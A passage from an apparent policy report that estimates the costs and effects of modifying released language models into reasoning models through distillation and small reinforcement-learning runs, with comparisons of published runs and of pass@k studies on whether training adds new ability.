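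Modifiers may also be able to spend less on the teacher model by buying fewer worked answers and training on them more times, though the extra passes add to the cost of training. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained raw pretrained models on 200 to 51,200 worked answers for 1 to 256 passes, and concluded that repeating the data was better than adding to it.

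By far the largest costs missing from the $50 figure are those of training the teacher and the base model. R1 cost $294,000 on top of the $5.6 million for V3, and Alibaba paid for Qwen2.5's pretraining. Modifiers do not pay these costs, though critics of the headline can fairly say that no one has built a reasoning model for $50. Muennighoff and colleagues published their questions and worked answers, so anyone repeating s1 can download those and the Qwen weights and pay only for the training run. The $50 figure is therefore a fair price for a copy, which matters for a rule about modifiers because it determines how many people can afford one. A rule that counts compute must also specify whether the modifier's total includes the teacher's compute.

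Some of the cost also moves from training to use, because whoever runs the model pays for its thinking on every question. On 366 competition problems from 2024, GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 tokens and solved 24.7%, while R1 used 8,793 thinking tokens and solved 61.8%. The 1,000 worked answers used to train s1 contain roughly 5 million tokens. s1 writes 7,320 tokens per problem, so it produces that many in answering about 700 questions.

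### Outside mathematics

Most of these recipes train and test on mathematics, so the student may have learned only to do well on one kind of test. The gains on GPQA do not fully rule this out, because some of the training data covered other subjects. About a quarter of R1's examples were programming tasks, and s1's 1,000 questions included 41 on biology and 32 on quantum theory.

Yu and colleagues ran a cleaner test, because their worked answers came only from mathematics problems. They scored the student models on GPQA, LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The table shows the average of the three scores.

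| Base model | Before | After right answers | After wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 17.1 | 23.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.4 | 37.3 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.7 | 32.2 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 34.7 | 34.5 |

All four models improved by 6 to 11 points. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the student learns a way of working, such as splitting up a problem and following a long argument through, which it can apply to knowledge it already has. Part of the gain may come simply from training on questions and answers, which should help a raw pretrained model on an exam because it has only learned to continue text. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already tuned to answer questions, still gained 6.5 points.

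The length of the worked answers seems to matter. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025), only fine-tuning on long worked answers consistently improved reasoning outside mathematics. Short worked answers and further pretraining on mathematics gave little or no benefit there.

However, training on another model's worked answers can also lower a model's scores. In Yu and colleagues' own tests, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 27.2% to 24.0% on GPQA after training on correct answers. *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026) reports a larger drop in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been distilled from R1. A second round of distillation, using selected worked answers from several teachers, raised the model's MATH-500 score from 92.1% to 93.5% but lowered its score on questions about tables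 from 87.3% to 80.5%. The researchers attribute the drop to the method. When they had the teachers build each answer together, step by step, the model reached 90.0% on the table questions and 93.9% on MATH-500.

Another reply comes from on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek also used for V4. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports consistent gains on science tests after training on mathematics alone. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that questions about programming or science, and even questions that only tested whether the student followed instructions, generally improved its mathematics. The teacher's model family mattered more than the subject of the questions. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities as well as its text, so it is easiest for modifiers whose teacher is a released model.

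Even within mathematics, gains can be narrow. *SimpleOPD* added problems with checkable answers to a training set of proofs. The student's score on a test of final answers rose from 80.1% to 81.1%, but its proof-writing score fell from 44.5% to 38.5%.

Worked answers also seem to add little factual knowledge. When DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on its few thousand starter examples, the model's score rose from 64.4% to 74.1% on MMLU-Pro, where reasoning helps, but fell from 20.1% to 17.8% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts.

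## What do small reinforcement-learning runs add, and what do they cost?

Reasoning RL, unlike distillation, needs no teacher model, but the model being trained has to generate its own training material, which takes chip time. In the first months of 2025, several groups repeated DeepSeek's recipe on small released models and published their settings. Their runs cost between $9 and roughly $103,000. Much of the difference in results comes from the base model rather than the amount spent.

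### Runs on raw pretrained models

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) posted a first replication on 25 January 2025, the month of R1's release, using a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and 8,000 problems. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), they extended it to ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families. They trained each model with GRPO on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In each round the model tried 1,024 problems eight times each, so a run of about 100 rounds produced about 820,000 rollouts.

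According to the *simpleRL reason* README, a run took about 15 hours on 16 H100 chips for a 7- or 14-billion-parameter model, and a day and a half on 64 H100s for a 32-billion-parameter model. The average score across six mathematics tests rose for all ten models.

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, used far more computation to train the same raw Qwen2.5 models. They collected about 129,000 problems and published their training data. They trained with PPO, making 64 attempts at each of 128 problems per round. The 32-billion-parameter model trained for 1,100 rounds, then for another 100 on about 13,000 problems that it had solved fewer than four times in 64 attempts.

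That model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on the same base model had reached 47.0%, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues stress that they needed only a tenth of the training steps. But they used 8,192 rollouts per step, compared with DeepSeek's 512. In total they generated about 9.8 million rollouts and DeepSeek roughly 5 million, so their run was probably more expensive.

### Runs on a distilled student

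Three other projects started from the smallest of the distilled R1 models, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Distillation had already trained it to write long reasoning, so the projects were refining that skill.

Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepScaleR on about 40,000 competition problems for 3,800 hours of A100 time (the A100 is the chip generation before the H100). Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1%, above the 40.0% they list for OpenAI's o1-preview. Dang and Ngo (*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, 2025) trained the Open-RS models on much smaller problem sets. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (*Tina*, 2025) reused the other groups' problems and rewards but trained only a LoRA adapter, on two L40S chips that rent for about $1 an hour each.

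The table lists these runs and a one-chip experiment from 2026. The scores are single-attempt accuracy before and after training.

| Run | Base model | Problems | Chips | Price | Basis of the price | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo, 7B | Qwen2.5, raw | 8,000 | 16 H100s, 15 hours | $600 | reported hours × 2026 rent | 0.3 → 15.6 | 64.6 → 78.2 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, 32B | Qwen2.5, raw | 8,000 | 64 H100s, 36 hours | $5,700 | reported hours × 2026 rent | 4.5 → 27.2 | 68.6 → 82.4 |
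| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 7B | Qwen2.5, raw | up to 129,000 | hours not published | $6,300 | outside estimate | 0.3 → 17.9 | 64.6 → 81.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32B | Qwen2.5, raw | up to 129,000 | hours not published | $103,000 | outside estimate | 4.5 → 48.1 | 68.6 → 92.2 |
| DeepScaleR | R1's 1.5B student | 40,000 | 3,800 A100-hours | $4,500 | developers' own figure | 28.8 → 43.1 | 82.8 → 87.8 |
| Open-RS3 | R1's 1.5B student | 7,000 | 96 A40-hours | $42 | reported hours × 2026 rent | 23.3 → 43.3 | 82.6 → 83.0 |
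| Tina, best version | R1's 1.5B student | 7,000 | 2 L40S chips | $9 | developers' own figure | 23.3 → 43.3 | 82.6 → 87.0 |
| One-chip study, best case | DeepScaleR | 7,000 | 1 A40, 24 hours | $7 | time limit × rent | 28.9 → 40.0 | – |

The "before" scores for Open-Reasoner-Zero come from SimpleRL-Zoo's tests of the same base models, and the Open-RS scores come from a retest by Wang, Asilis and colleagues.

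Akgül and colleagues made the outside estimates and converted them to 2026 rental prices, at $2.49 per H100-hour. For Open-Reasoner-Zero, they took the number of rounds from the published charts and the time per round from SimpleRL-Zoo, then added 50% to 100% for the second model that PPO has to train. The two figures are midpoints of wide ranges. Akgül and colleagues were also promoting a cheaper method of their own, which looks better beside an expensive rival. Still, $103,000 is not unreasonable, since Open-Reasoner-Zero used 12 times as many rollouts as SimpleRL-Zoo, and adding 50% for the second model brings the cost to 18 times SimpleRL-Zoo's. If Open-Reasoner-Zero's rollouts were longer on average, the true cost was higher.

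None of the prices covers salaries or failed attempts. Wang, Asilis and colleagues report that reproducing the best version of Tina costs $9 and reproducing every experiment in their paper costs $526.

### The same model, four scores

Four groups have tested DeepScaleR on AIME 2024. Its developers got 43.1%, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. Wang, Asilis and colleagues got 36.7% from one attempt per problem, the one-chip study got 28.9%, and Akgül and colleagues got 7.5%.

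The prompts probably explain much of the lowest figure. Akgül and colleagues asked the distilled models for "a concise solution", which works against models that rely on long reasoning. They also gave all the Qwen2.5 models the same plain prompt, although Open-Reasoner-Zero had trained with a special template. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32-billion-parameter model scored 6.7% on AIME 2024 in their test, against the 48.1% its developers reported. So even when one group tests a model the same way before and after training, the prompt can favour one version.

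Tina's rise from 23.3% to 43.3% means 13 correct answers instead of 7, from a single attempt at each of 30 problems. Wang, Asilis and colleagues also tested every copy of the model they saved during training and reported the one that scored best, which inflates its scores somewhat. The average over six tests, which rose from 41.2% to 50.6%, is a steadier measure of the gain, but the same selection affects it.

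### What drives the bill

The compute for a run is roughly proportional to the number of rollouts times their length times the size of the model, and the open runs differ widely in all three.

The effect of model size on cost is the easiest to isolate. SimpleRL-Zoo trained a 7-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model on the same 8,000 problems. The larger model was 4.6 times the size, but its run cost almost ten times as much. Larger models have to be split across more chips, which then spend time exchanging data, and the models may also write longer answers.

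The best evidence on rollout length comes from Luo and colleagues, who found that copying R1's settings, with rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens and about 8,000 updates, would take at least 70,000 A100-hours even for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At the hourly price they paid, that is about $83,000. They cut this by a factor of 18 by starting from a distilled model and keeping rollouts short at first. They raised the limit to 16,000 tokens after 1,040 updates and to 24,000 after 1,520, so that the model learned what it could from short attempts before moving to longer ones, which take more compute.

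The number of rollouts varies most. Open-Reasoner-Zero's larger run generated nearly 10 million, and SimpleRL-Zoo's runs generated about 820,000. Wang, Asilis and colleagues saved the best version of Tina after 450 updates, when it had generated only about 14,000.

### What LoRA and small problem sets save

Wang, Asilis and colleagues trained a Tina model on DeepScaleR's own problems for $84, compared with $4,500 for the original, and its average over the six tests was almost the same (48.4% against 48.7%). LoRA mainly saves memory, and the two runs differed in many other ways, so it does not explain the whole saving. DeepScaleR's settings imply about 2 million attempts of up to 24,000 tokens each. Tina made four attempts at each problem, or 161,000 in a full pass, and limited each to 3,584 tokens.

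Open-RS3 is a fairer comparison because it was also a small run. Training all the weights cost $42, while training an adapter on the same problems cost $15 and gave slightly better scores. Part of this roughly threefold saving may come from the difference in chips. Training an adapter also takes less memory, which let Wang, Asilis and colleagues generate rollouts and train on the same two chips, where groups often set aside separate chips for generation.

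Smaller problem sets save money only if the run stops sooner. In Tina's comparison of seven data sets, every run produced its best saved copy after between 13% and 58% of one pass over the problems. The run on 93,700 problems peaked after about 12,000 of them and the run on 1,390 problems after about 800, with average scores of 49.3% and 48.5% respectively. Dang and Ngo saw the same pattern in Open-RS, where scores rose quickly in the first 50 to 100 updates and then fell. A modifier who stops at the right moment needs little data, but has to pay for testing to find it. For Tina's best run, testing all the saved copies cost $17, more than the training.

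Hu, Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. In their tests, going from 7,500 problems to 57,000 steadily improved the model, and training on MATH alone soon stopped helping. The results probably differ because the models had different starting points. Hu, Zhang and colleagues trained raw models for many hundreds of rounds, long enough to learn all they could from a small set, whereas R1's student needed only a little more training.

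### Training on one problem

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on a single problem substantially improved test scores, in some cases as much as training on thousands of problems. Scores kept rising after the model had mastered the problem, and the gains extended to other subjects.

Each batch contains different attempts at the problem, some right and some wrong, so the model can learn which habits lead to correct answers. The paper's explanation is that the base model already had the ability, and a little exploration was enough to bring it out.

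Training on a single problem spares the modifier from collecting data, but it doesn't reduce compute in proportion, because the model still has to generate every rollout. Thousands of attempts at one problem take as much compute as one attempt at each of thousands of problems.

### One chip for a day

In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) gave each run a fixed budget of 24 hours on one A40 chip, which costs about $7.20 and is enough for fewer than 300 updates. They trained LoRA adapters on five small models, using the 7,000 Open-RS problems, eight rollouts per problem and the same 3,584-token limit as Tina.

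DeepScaleR, which had already undergone $4,500 worth of reinforcement learning, gained the most. Its scores rose from 28.9% to 40.0% on AIME 2024, from 17.7% to 28.1% on AIME 2025, and from 58.8% to 79.2% on AMC 2023, an easier American competition.

Part of this gain is probably the model recovering ability it already had. DeepScaleR's developers had measured 43.1% on AIME 2024 before any of this training, and the model still scored below that afterward. On AMC 2023 it finished above their 73.6%. Khan and colleagues suggest that the model, which had trained with a much higher length limit, was learning to be concise and adjusting to the reward more than it was acquiring new reasoning.

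Two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B, improved on MATH-500 but not on the competition problems. Their competition scores before and after training differed by no more than a tenth of a point on all nine measures. This is odd for models whose weights have changed, and may point to a fault in the competition test.

The other two models already specialised in mathematics or reasoning, and the training did little to improve them. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B became unstable with the largest adapters, and its MATH-500 score fell sharply. It ended with 18.9% on AMC 2023, down from 22.2%. Qwen3-0.6B nearly collapsed with large adapters and barely changed with small ones. Khan and colleagues think that a few hundred noisy updates can damage a model that is already close to its best.

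They also found that small, rank-8 adapters consistently failed and that rank 256 worked best. In Tina's tests, ranks from 4 to 64 all gave average scores between 47% and 49%. The two studies used different base models and tests, so neither result settles how large an adapter a modifier needs.

### Larger released models

Most of these prices are for models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, which few people would choose for serious work. SimpleRL-Zoo's $5,700 run on Qwen2.5-32B is the best-documented cheap reinforcement-learning run on a larger model. It raised the model's score by 23 points on AIME 2024 and 14 on MATH-500. Akgül and colleagues say they matched such runs on the same model for $25 without a reinforcement-learning loop, but they measured this with their own test, which used an unfamiliar prompt.

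For small runs, imitating a teacher model is much better value than reinforcement learning. The distilled model s1 reached 50.0% on AIME 2024 after seven chip-hours of training, while Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning, reached 48.1% at an estimated cost of $103,000. The test conditions and starting models differed, but a modifier with access to a teacher model would have little reason to pay for reinforcement learning.

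R1-Zero's training cost can be used to estimate the cost of small runs on the largest released models. DeepSeek paid about $202,000 for 5.3 million rollouts on V3-Base, or a little under four cents each. At that rate, a run on this 671-billion-parameter model would cost about $31,000 with as many rollouts as SimpleRL-Zoo's, and about $550 with as many as Tina's. Tina started from a student that could already reason, however, so a $550 run might improve a raw model very little. *Ring-Zero* (2026) has since scaled reinforcement learning on raw models to a trillion parameters.

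Equipment is a bigger obstacle than price at this scale, since DeepSeek used 512 chips at once. Hosted training services let customers buy a small run without renting hundreds of chips. Tinker, which Thinking Machines opened in October 2025, runs the chips, trains LoRA adapters on large released models and bills by the token. If R1-Zero's rollouts averaged 4,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumed, DeepSeek paid about $9.50 per million tokens for generation and training together, so a service that charges less would be cheaper than DeepSeek's own cluster was.

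### Where small runs fail

A weak base model gains little on hard problems. In SimpleRL-Zoo, Mistral-7B went from 21.2% to 75.0% on GSM8K's school word problems, but only from 4.2% to 15.8% on MATH-500, and it stayed near zero on the AIME. Zeng and colleagues had to train it on the easiest problems, because on MATH problems from the top three difficulty levels it almost never earned a reward and its answers grew longer without getting better. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, did worst when trained on the easiest set, where it learned too little.

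Extra rules in the reward can also keep a weak model from learning. When Zeng and colleagues deducted a point for answers in the wrong format, Llama-3.1-8B optimized for the format, failed to learn the mathematics and collapsed. Ordinary fine-tuning beforehand did not help either. When they fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on general examples for up to 4,000 steps before reinforcement learning, its average score afterwards was 34.0%, compared with 49.6% without that stage. Those examples did not contain long reasoning, unlike the ones R1's student learned from.

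Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, put the matter of difficulty into a formula:

relative budget = token limit per rollout / average tokens the base model needs to reach a correct solution

If the ratio is close to zero, successful rollouts are so rare that the number of rollouts needed for learning becomes very large. If the ratio is very large, the model succeeds easily and each update adds little. In their experiments, learning was most efficient at a ratio between 1.5 and 2. A modifier who shortens rollouts to save money also lowers the ratio, which can leave the model unable to learn harder problems. Gradually lengthening rollouts, as Luo and colleagues did, is one way to avoid this.

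The theory leaves out problems that the base model never solves, because the average would be infinite. Modifiers leave them out in practice too. Before training, Hu, Zhang and colleagues removed every problem with a pass rate of zero, along with those that were too easy. More attempts per problem help when success is rare but possible. Each extra attempt costs as much as the first, however, so the hardest problems a model can learn from are also the most expensive.

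The evidence on subjects other than mathematics is mixed. Wang, Asilis and colleagues retested DeepScaleR and found that it had gained 13 points on AIME 2024 but nothing on GPQA, where it scored 31.8% before and after training. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, four of the five fully trained models they retested did worse than the student model they started from.

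SimpleRL-Zoo seems to show the reverse, but most of the gain it reports probably came from the model learning to give its answer in a form the test could read. After training on mathematics alone, Qwen2.5-32B rose from 62.7% to 82.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Hu, Zhang and colleagues measured 83.3% for the same model without that training. On the harder MMLU-Pro, they measured 55.1% for the raw model, 69.2% for Alibaba's ordinary tuned version and 74.4% for their own model, so only about five points of the gain are beyond what ordinary tuning provides.

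## Is the gain a new ability or one the released model already had?

A few dollars' worth of training can raise a released model's test scores, but researchers disagree about why. Some think the weights already contain the ability and training only makes the model use it more reliably. If so, the release was the decisive act, and the developer could have found much of what modifiers will bring out by giving the model many attempts at each problem before publishing it. Others think training can give a model abilities it did not have. If they are right, the modifier has made something new, which no test of the original model would have revealed. A rule based on the amount of compute used does not distinguish between these cases.

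Researchers distinguish a new ability from an existing one by comparing pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after training. A model that has only become more reliable loses its lead when both models get hundreds of attempts, because the base model eventually finds the same solutions, while a model that has learned something new keeps solving problems that the base model misses every time.

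### Giving the base model hundreds of attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama base models with versions that other groups, mostly SimpleRL-Zoo, had trained with reasoning RL. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. The pattern was the same for programming problems and problems with pictures.

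They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. The table shows the model's scores during training. The "new problems" come from the same collection, but the model did not train on them.

| Updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
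|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 450 updates, the model solved almost three times as many new problems on the first attempt as it had before training, but fewer within 256 attempts. Five other reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results.

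The base and trained models also solved many of the same problems. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its base model solved 19 of those.

As with SimpleRL-Zoo's gains on MMLU, part of the improvement probably comes from learning to give a readable answer, which raises pass@1 a lot but pass@256 very little. The raw model's 34.5% on MATH-500 is low because Yue and colleagues gave it no examples of how to format an answer. SimpleRL-Zoo reports 64.6% for the same model.

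Lucky guesses can inflate scores on this test. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and Yue and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts per AIME problem, enough for random guessing to hit the right number 64% of the time. Guessing also favours the base model, whose answers vary more. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read each model's working on the AIME problems it solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six.

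Their standard may have been lenient. One of the two solutions that the paper prints as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the model still gets the right answer, 73. The programming results are more convincing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck.

By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 stayed well ahead of its own base model no matter how many attempts both were given. Imitating a stronger model therefore seems to add ability the base model lacked, although the teacher already had it.

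Even where Yue and colleagues are right that the released model already had an ability, it is of limited use if it appears once in 256 attempts. The user has to pay for all the attempts and recognise the right one, which is easy for a program with tests and hard for most other work. Training that raises the success rate on a problem from one in 256 to one in two changes what most people can do with the model.

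### Which tokens the training changes

Akgül and colleagues examined individual tokens to find the source of the gain. They used four pairs of models, each a base model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. They had each base model answer the MATH-500 problems and checked, at every position, which token its trained version would have chosen next.

The two models disagreed at only 1% to 4% of positions. Where they did, the trained model's choice was almost always among the base model's five most likely tokens, and on average it was the base model's second choice. It fell outside the top five at no more than 0.12% of all positions. The disagreements clustered where the base model was less certain. Its entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, was 8 to 13 times as high at those positions as elsewhere.

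These figures fit the view that training only steers the model, but they do not rule out that it adds a new ability. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, 1% is ten positions. If the base model picks the better token one time in four at each of these positions, it will pick the better token at all ten about once in a million attempts. So it could give every token a reasonable probability and still almost never write the whole solution.

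Akgül and colleagues then had the base model write, replaced its token with the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed, and let it continue from there. With these replacements, the base model matched the trained model's accuracy exactly. This follows almost entirely from the set-up. Both models always took their most likely token, so replacing the base model's token at every disagreement produces the same text the trained model would have written.

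In a more informative variant of the test, the researchers used the trained model's choice only where the base model's entropy exceeded a threshold, whether or not the two models disagreed there. This affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. It matched the trained model's score for one pair of models, came close for a second and scored much higher than the base model for the other two. Random replacements from the base model's 20 most likely tokens did not help and often hurt. Much of the gain therefore comes from better choices at a few uncertain points.

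In a third experiment, they trained a LoRA adapter to copy the trained model's probabilities on 100 randomly chosen problems. With less than 0.5% as many parameters as the base model, the adapter matched the trained model on MATH-500 and GSM8K for all four pairs. On one of these benchmarks, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 23.3% before training and 49.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning, while an adapter with 688,000 parameters reached 48.2%. This shows that the change is small and easy to copy, but not that the base model already had the ability, since a small adapter could also add a new one.

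### ReasonMaxxer

If training only corrects a few choices, a modifier may not need repeated rounds of rollouts and updates. Akgül and colleagues built ReasonMaxxer to test this. The base model makes 20 attempts at each of 150 mathematics problems. The method keeps 50 problems that the model solved on some attempts but not all, which leaves 1,000 attempts. Each attempt gets an advantage, calculated with GRPO's formula.

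The model then trains on these attempts once, in about 125 updates that change only a LoRA adapter. At uncertain positions, training raises the probability of tokens from successful attempts and lowers the probability of tokens from failed ones, in proportion to the advantage. At all other positions, a penalty keeps the model close to its original probabilities.

Akgül and colleagues describe the method as free of reinforcement learning, but it is close to a single round of GRPO. It learns from the model's own attempts and a right-or-wrong reward, though the updated model doesn't write new attempts. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B on only the successful attempts raised its MATH-500 score from 29.8% to 39.8%, while training on both successful and failed attempts raised it to 50.2%.

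The table gives the average score on six mathematics tests, with the price of each training run in brackets.

| Base model | Before | SimpleRL-Zoo | Open-Reasoner-Zero | ReasonMaxxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2 | 28.7 ($200) | 24.6 ($1,200) | 28.2 ($4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1 | 41.0 ($600) | 48.5 ($6,300) | 47.2 ($5) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.9 | 46.1 ($600) | – | 46.3 ($5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3 | 40.9 ($5,737) | 43.6 ($103,000) | 44.0 ($25) |
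| Mistral-7B | 5.6 | 5.5 ($600) | – | 8.9 ($8) |

ReasonMaxxer does not always score higher. On Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero has the higher average and does better on five of the six tests, including MATH-500, where it scores 73.2% and ReasonMaxxer scores 70.6%.

The price comparison is also weaker than it looks. Akgül and colleagues measured their own costs, but they estimated all of Open-Reasoner-Zero's and scaled the $200 for SimpleRL-Zoo's smallest run from a larger one. The $600 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 run is based on published hours, however, and ReasonMaxxer is still about 120 times cheaper than that. The comparison leaves out Tina, a $9 adapter run that Akgül also worked on, which would have been a fairer rival.

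The results for models built on R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student are the least reliable. On MATH-500, Akgül and colleagues measured 43.6% for the student and 50.2% for DeepScaleR, each about 40 points below what its developers reported. ReasonMaxxer raised the student's score to 66.2%, still far below the score DeepSeek reported for the unmodified student.

As with their low AIME scores, the prompt probably explains part of this, and a length limit may explain more. The paper's appendix gives a limit of 8,192 tokens per sequence in training and no separate limit for testing. If the same limit applied in the tests, it would have cut off long answers, and DeepScaleR had trained with rollouts of up to 24,000 tokens. In that case, ReasonMaxxer may mainly have taught the student to finish within the limit.

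Other gains on this student are doubtful too. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several versions of it trained with reinforcement learning and found that most were not significantly better than the student. Only DeepScaleR was clearly better across the tests.

The best evidence for ReasonMaxxer comes from the comparisons on raw Qwen models, where 1,000 of the model's own attempts and an answer key were enough to match SimpleRL-Zoo's runs. So a short run of ordinary reinforcement learning on such a model probably adds little that the model could not already do some of the time.

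### Runs in which more attempts also did better

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger modification. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, started from Kimi K2.5, a released model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor first continued pretraining the model on data that was mostly code, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on software tasks in which the model reads and edits files, runs commands and searches the web.

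During reinforcement learning, the model's average score and its best-of-k score (the best result from several attempts) both rose. They also rose on a separate set of test tasks, some of them from Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench. Cursor concludes that the training did more than raise the odds of solutions the model could already produce.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than a pass@256 test would provide. For small k, best-of-k also rises when a model only becomes more reliable at tasks it could already solve. If the chance of solving a task goes from 1% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts goes from 15% to 56%. The comparison also begins after the extra pretraining, so it cannot show how much the same reinforcement learning would have improved Kimi K2.5 as released.

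Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled all the training data, so they knew what the base model had learned. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems that need 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then used GRPO on problems of different lengths and tested on problems with up to 20 operations. To rule out lucky guesses, they counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

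On problems of the length the model had seen in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, the pattern Yue and colleagues found. On longer problems, it could also raise pass@128, by up to 42%. Pass@128 rose consistently when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally. Training on easier or much harder problems worked less well.

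In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the base model's pretraining data used a particular setting for the word problems, such as a school instead of a zoo. When the share was zero or 0.1%, reinforcement learning could not teach the model to solve problems in that setting. When it was 1%, consisting only of simple two-operation problems, reinforcement learning could teach the model to solve problems there with up to 20 operations. In these experiments, then, training produced new ability by combining simple skills the model already had. But the models were tiny and the problems artificial, and nobody can check in the same way what was in a large released model's pretraining data.

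### Why the results differ

One part of the explanation is how much room the base model has to improve. Qwen2.5-7B solves 96% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts, so no training could raise that figure much. Zhang and colleagues argue that standard mathematics and programming tests largely cover what models have already seen in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning only makes models more reliable on such material. But Qwen2.5-7B missed about 31% of the new Omni-MATH problems, and training did not reduce that share despite the room for improvement.

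The scale of training may also matter, though no study has isolated its effect. In Yue and colleagues' run, the model went through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times. By the end it solved 42.5% of them at the first attempt, against 28.3% of the new problems, which suggests that it had partly memorised them. Cursor, by contrast, never trained on the same task twice. When Yue and colleagues used 32 attempts per problem instead of 8, pass@128 improved, but they could run only 220 updates and the base model still did better. They leave open whether more training could overtake it. *CoScale-RL* (2026) mentions an approach called ProRL, whose developers claim that prolonged reinforcement learning can raise the limit by itself, but describes this as still difficult without a large set of worked answers.

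Cursor's continued pretraining could be as important as its reinforcement learning. In a test on a smaller Qwen model, Cursor continued the pretraining by three different amounts and then ran the same reinforcement learning on each version. The versions that predicted the company's code better after pretraining earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with a fixed amount of compute. On the hardest problems, splitting it between the two stages beat using it all for reinforcement learning by 10.8%.

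Whether training adds a new ability may also depend on the kind of task. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. They gave the original and trained models 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The original model solved 77 of these questions at least once. The model trained with GRPO on 200 other questions solved 81, and the model fine-tuned on expert examples of the same 200 questions solved 73.

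Those gains are small. On mathematics without the search tool, which was not part of the training, the trained model solved three problems that the base model had missed and missed three that the base model had solved. Chance can therefore change the results on several problems, so a net gain of four is weak evidence of a new ability.

A little help from a teacher seems to make a larger difference. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (June 2026) tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the AIME and MATH-500. Ordinary reasoning RL lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 points, in line with the results of Yue and colleagues. Cai, Fang and colleagues attribute this to GRPO giving zero advantages when every attempt fails, which happens on problems beyond the model's reach.

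To get past this, Cai and colleagues had the model try each training problem 256 times. They picked ten problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it did not solve at all, and had a teacher write solutions. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions, ran GRPO again and repeated the cycle twice. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base model's. Worked solutions to about 60 problems were therefore enough for the model to solve new problems.

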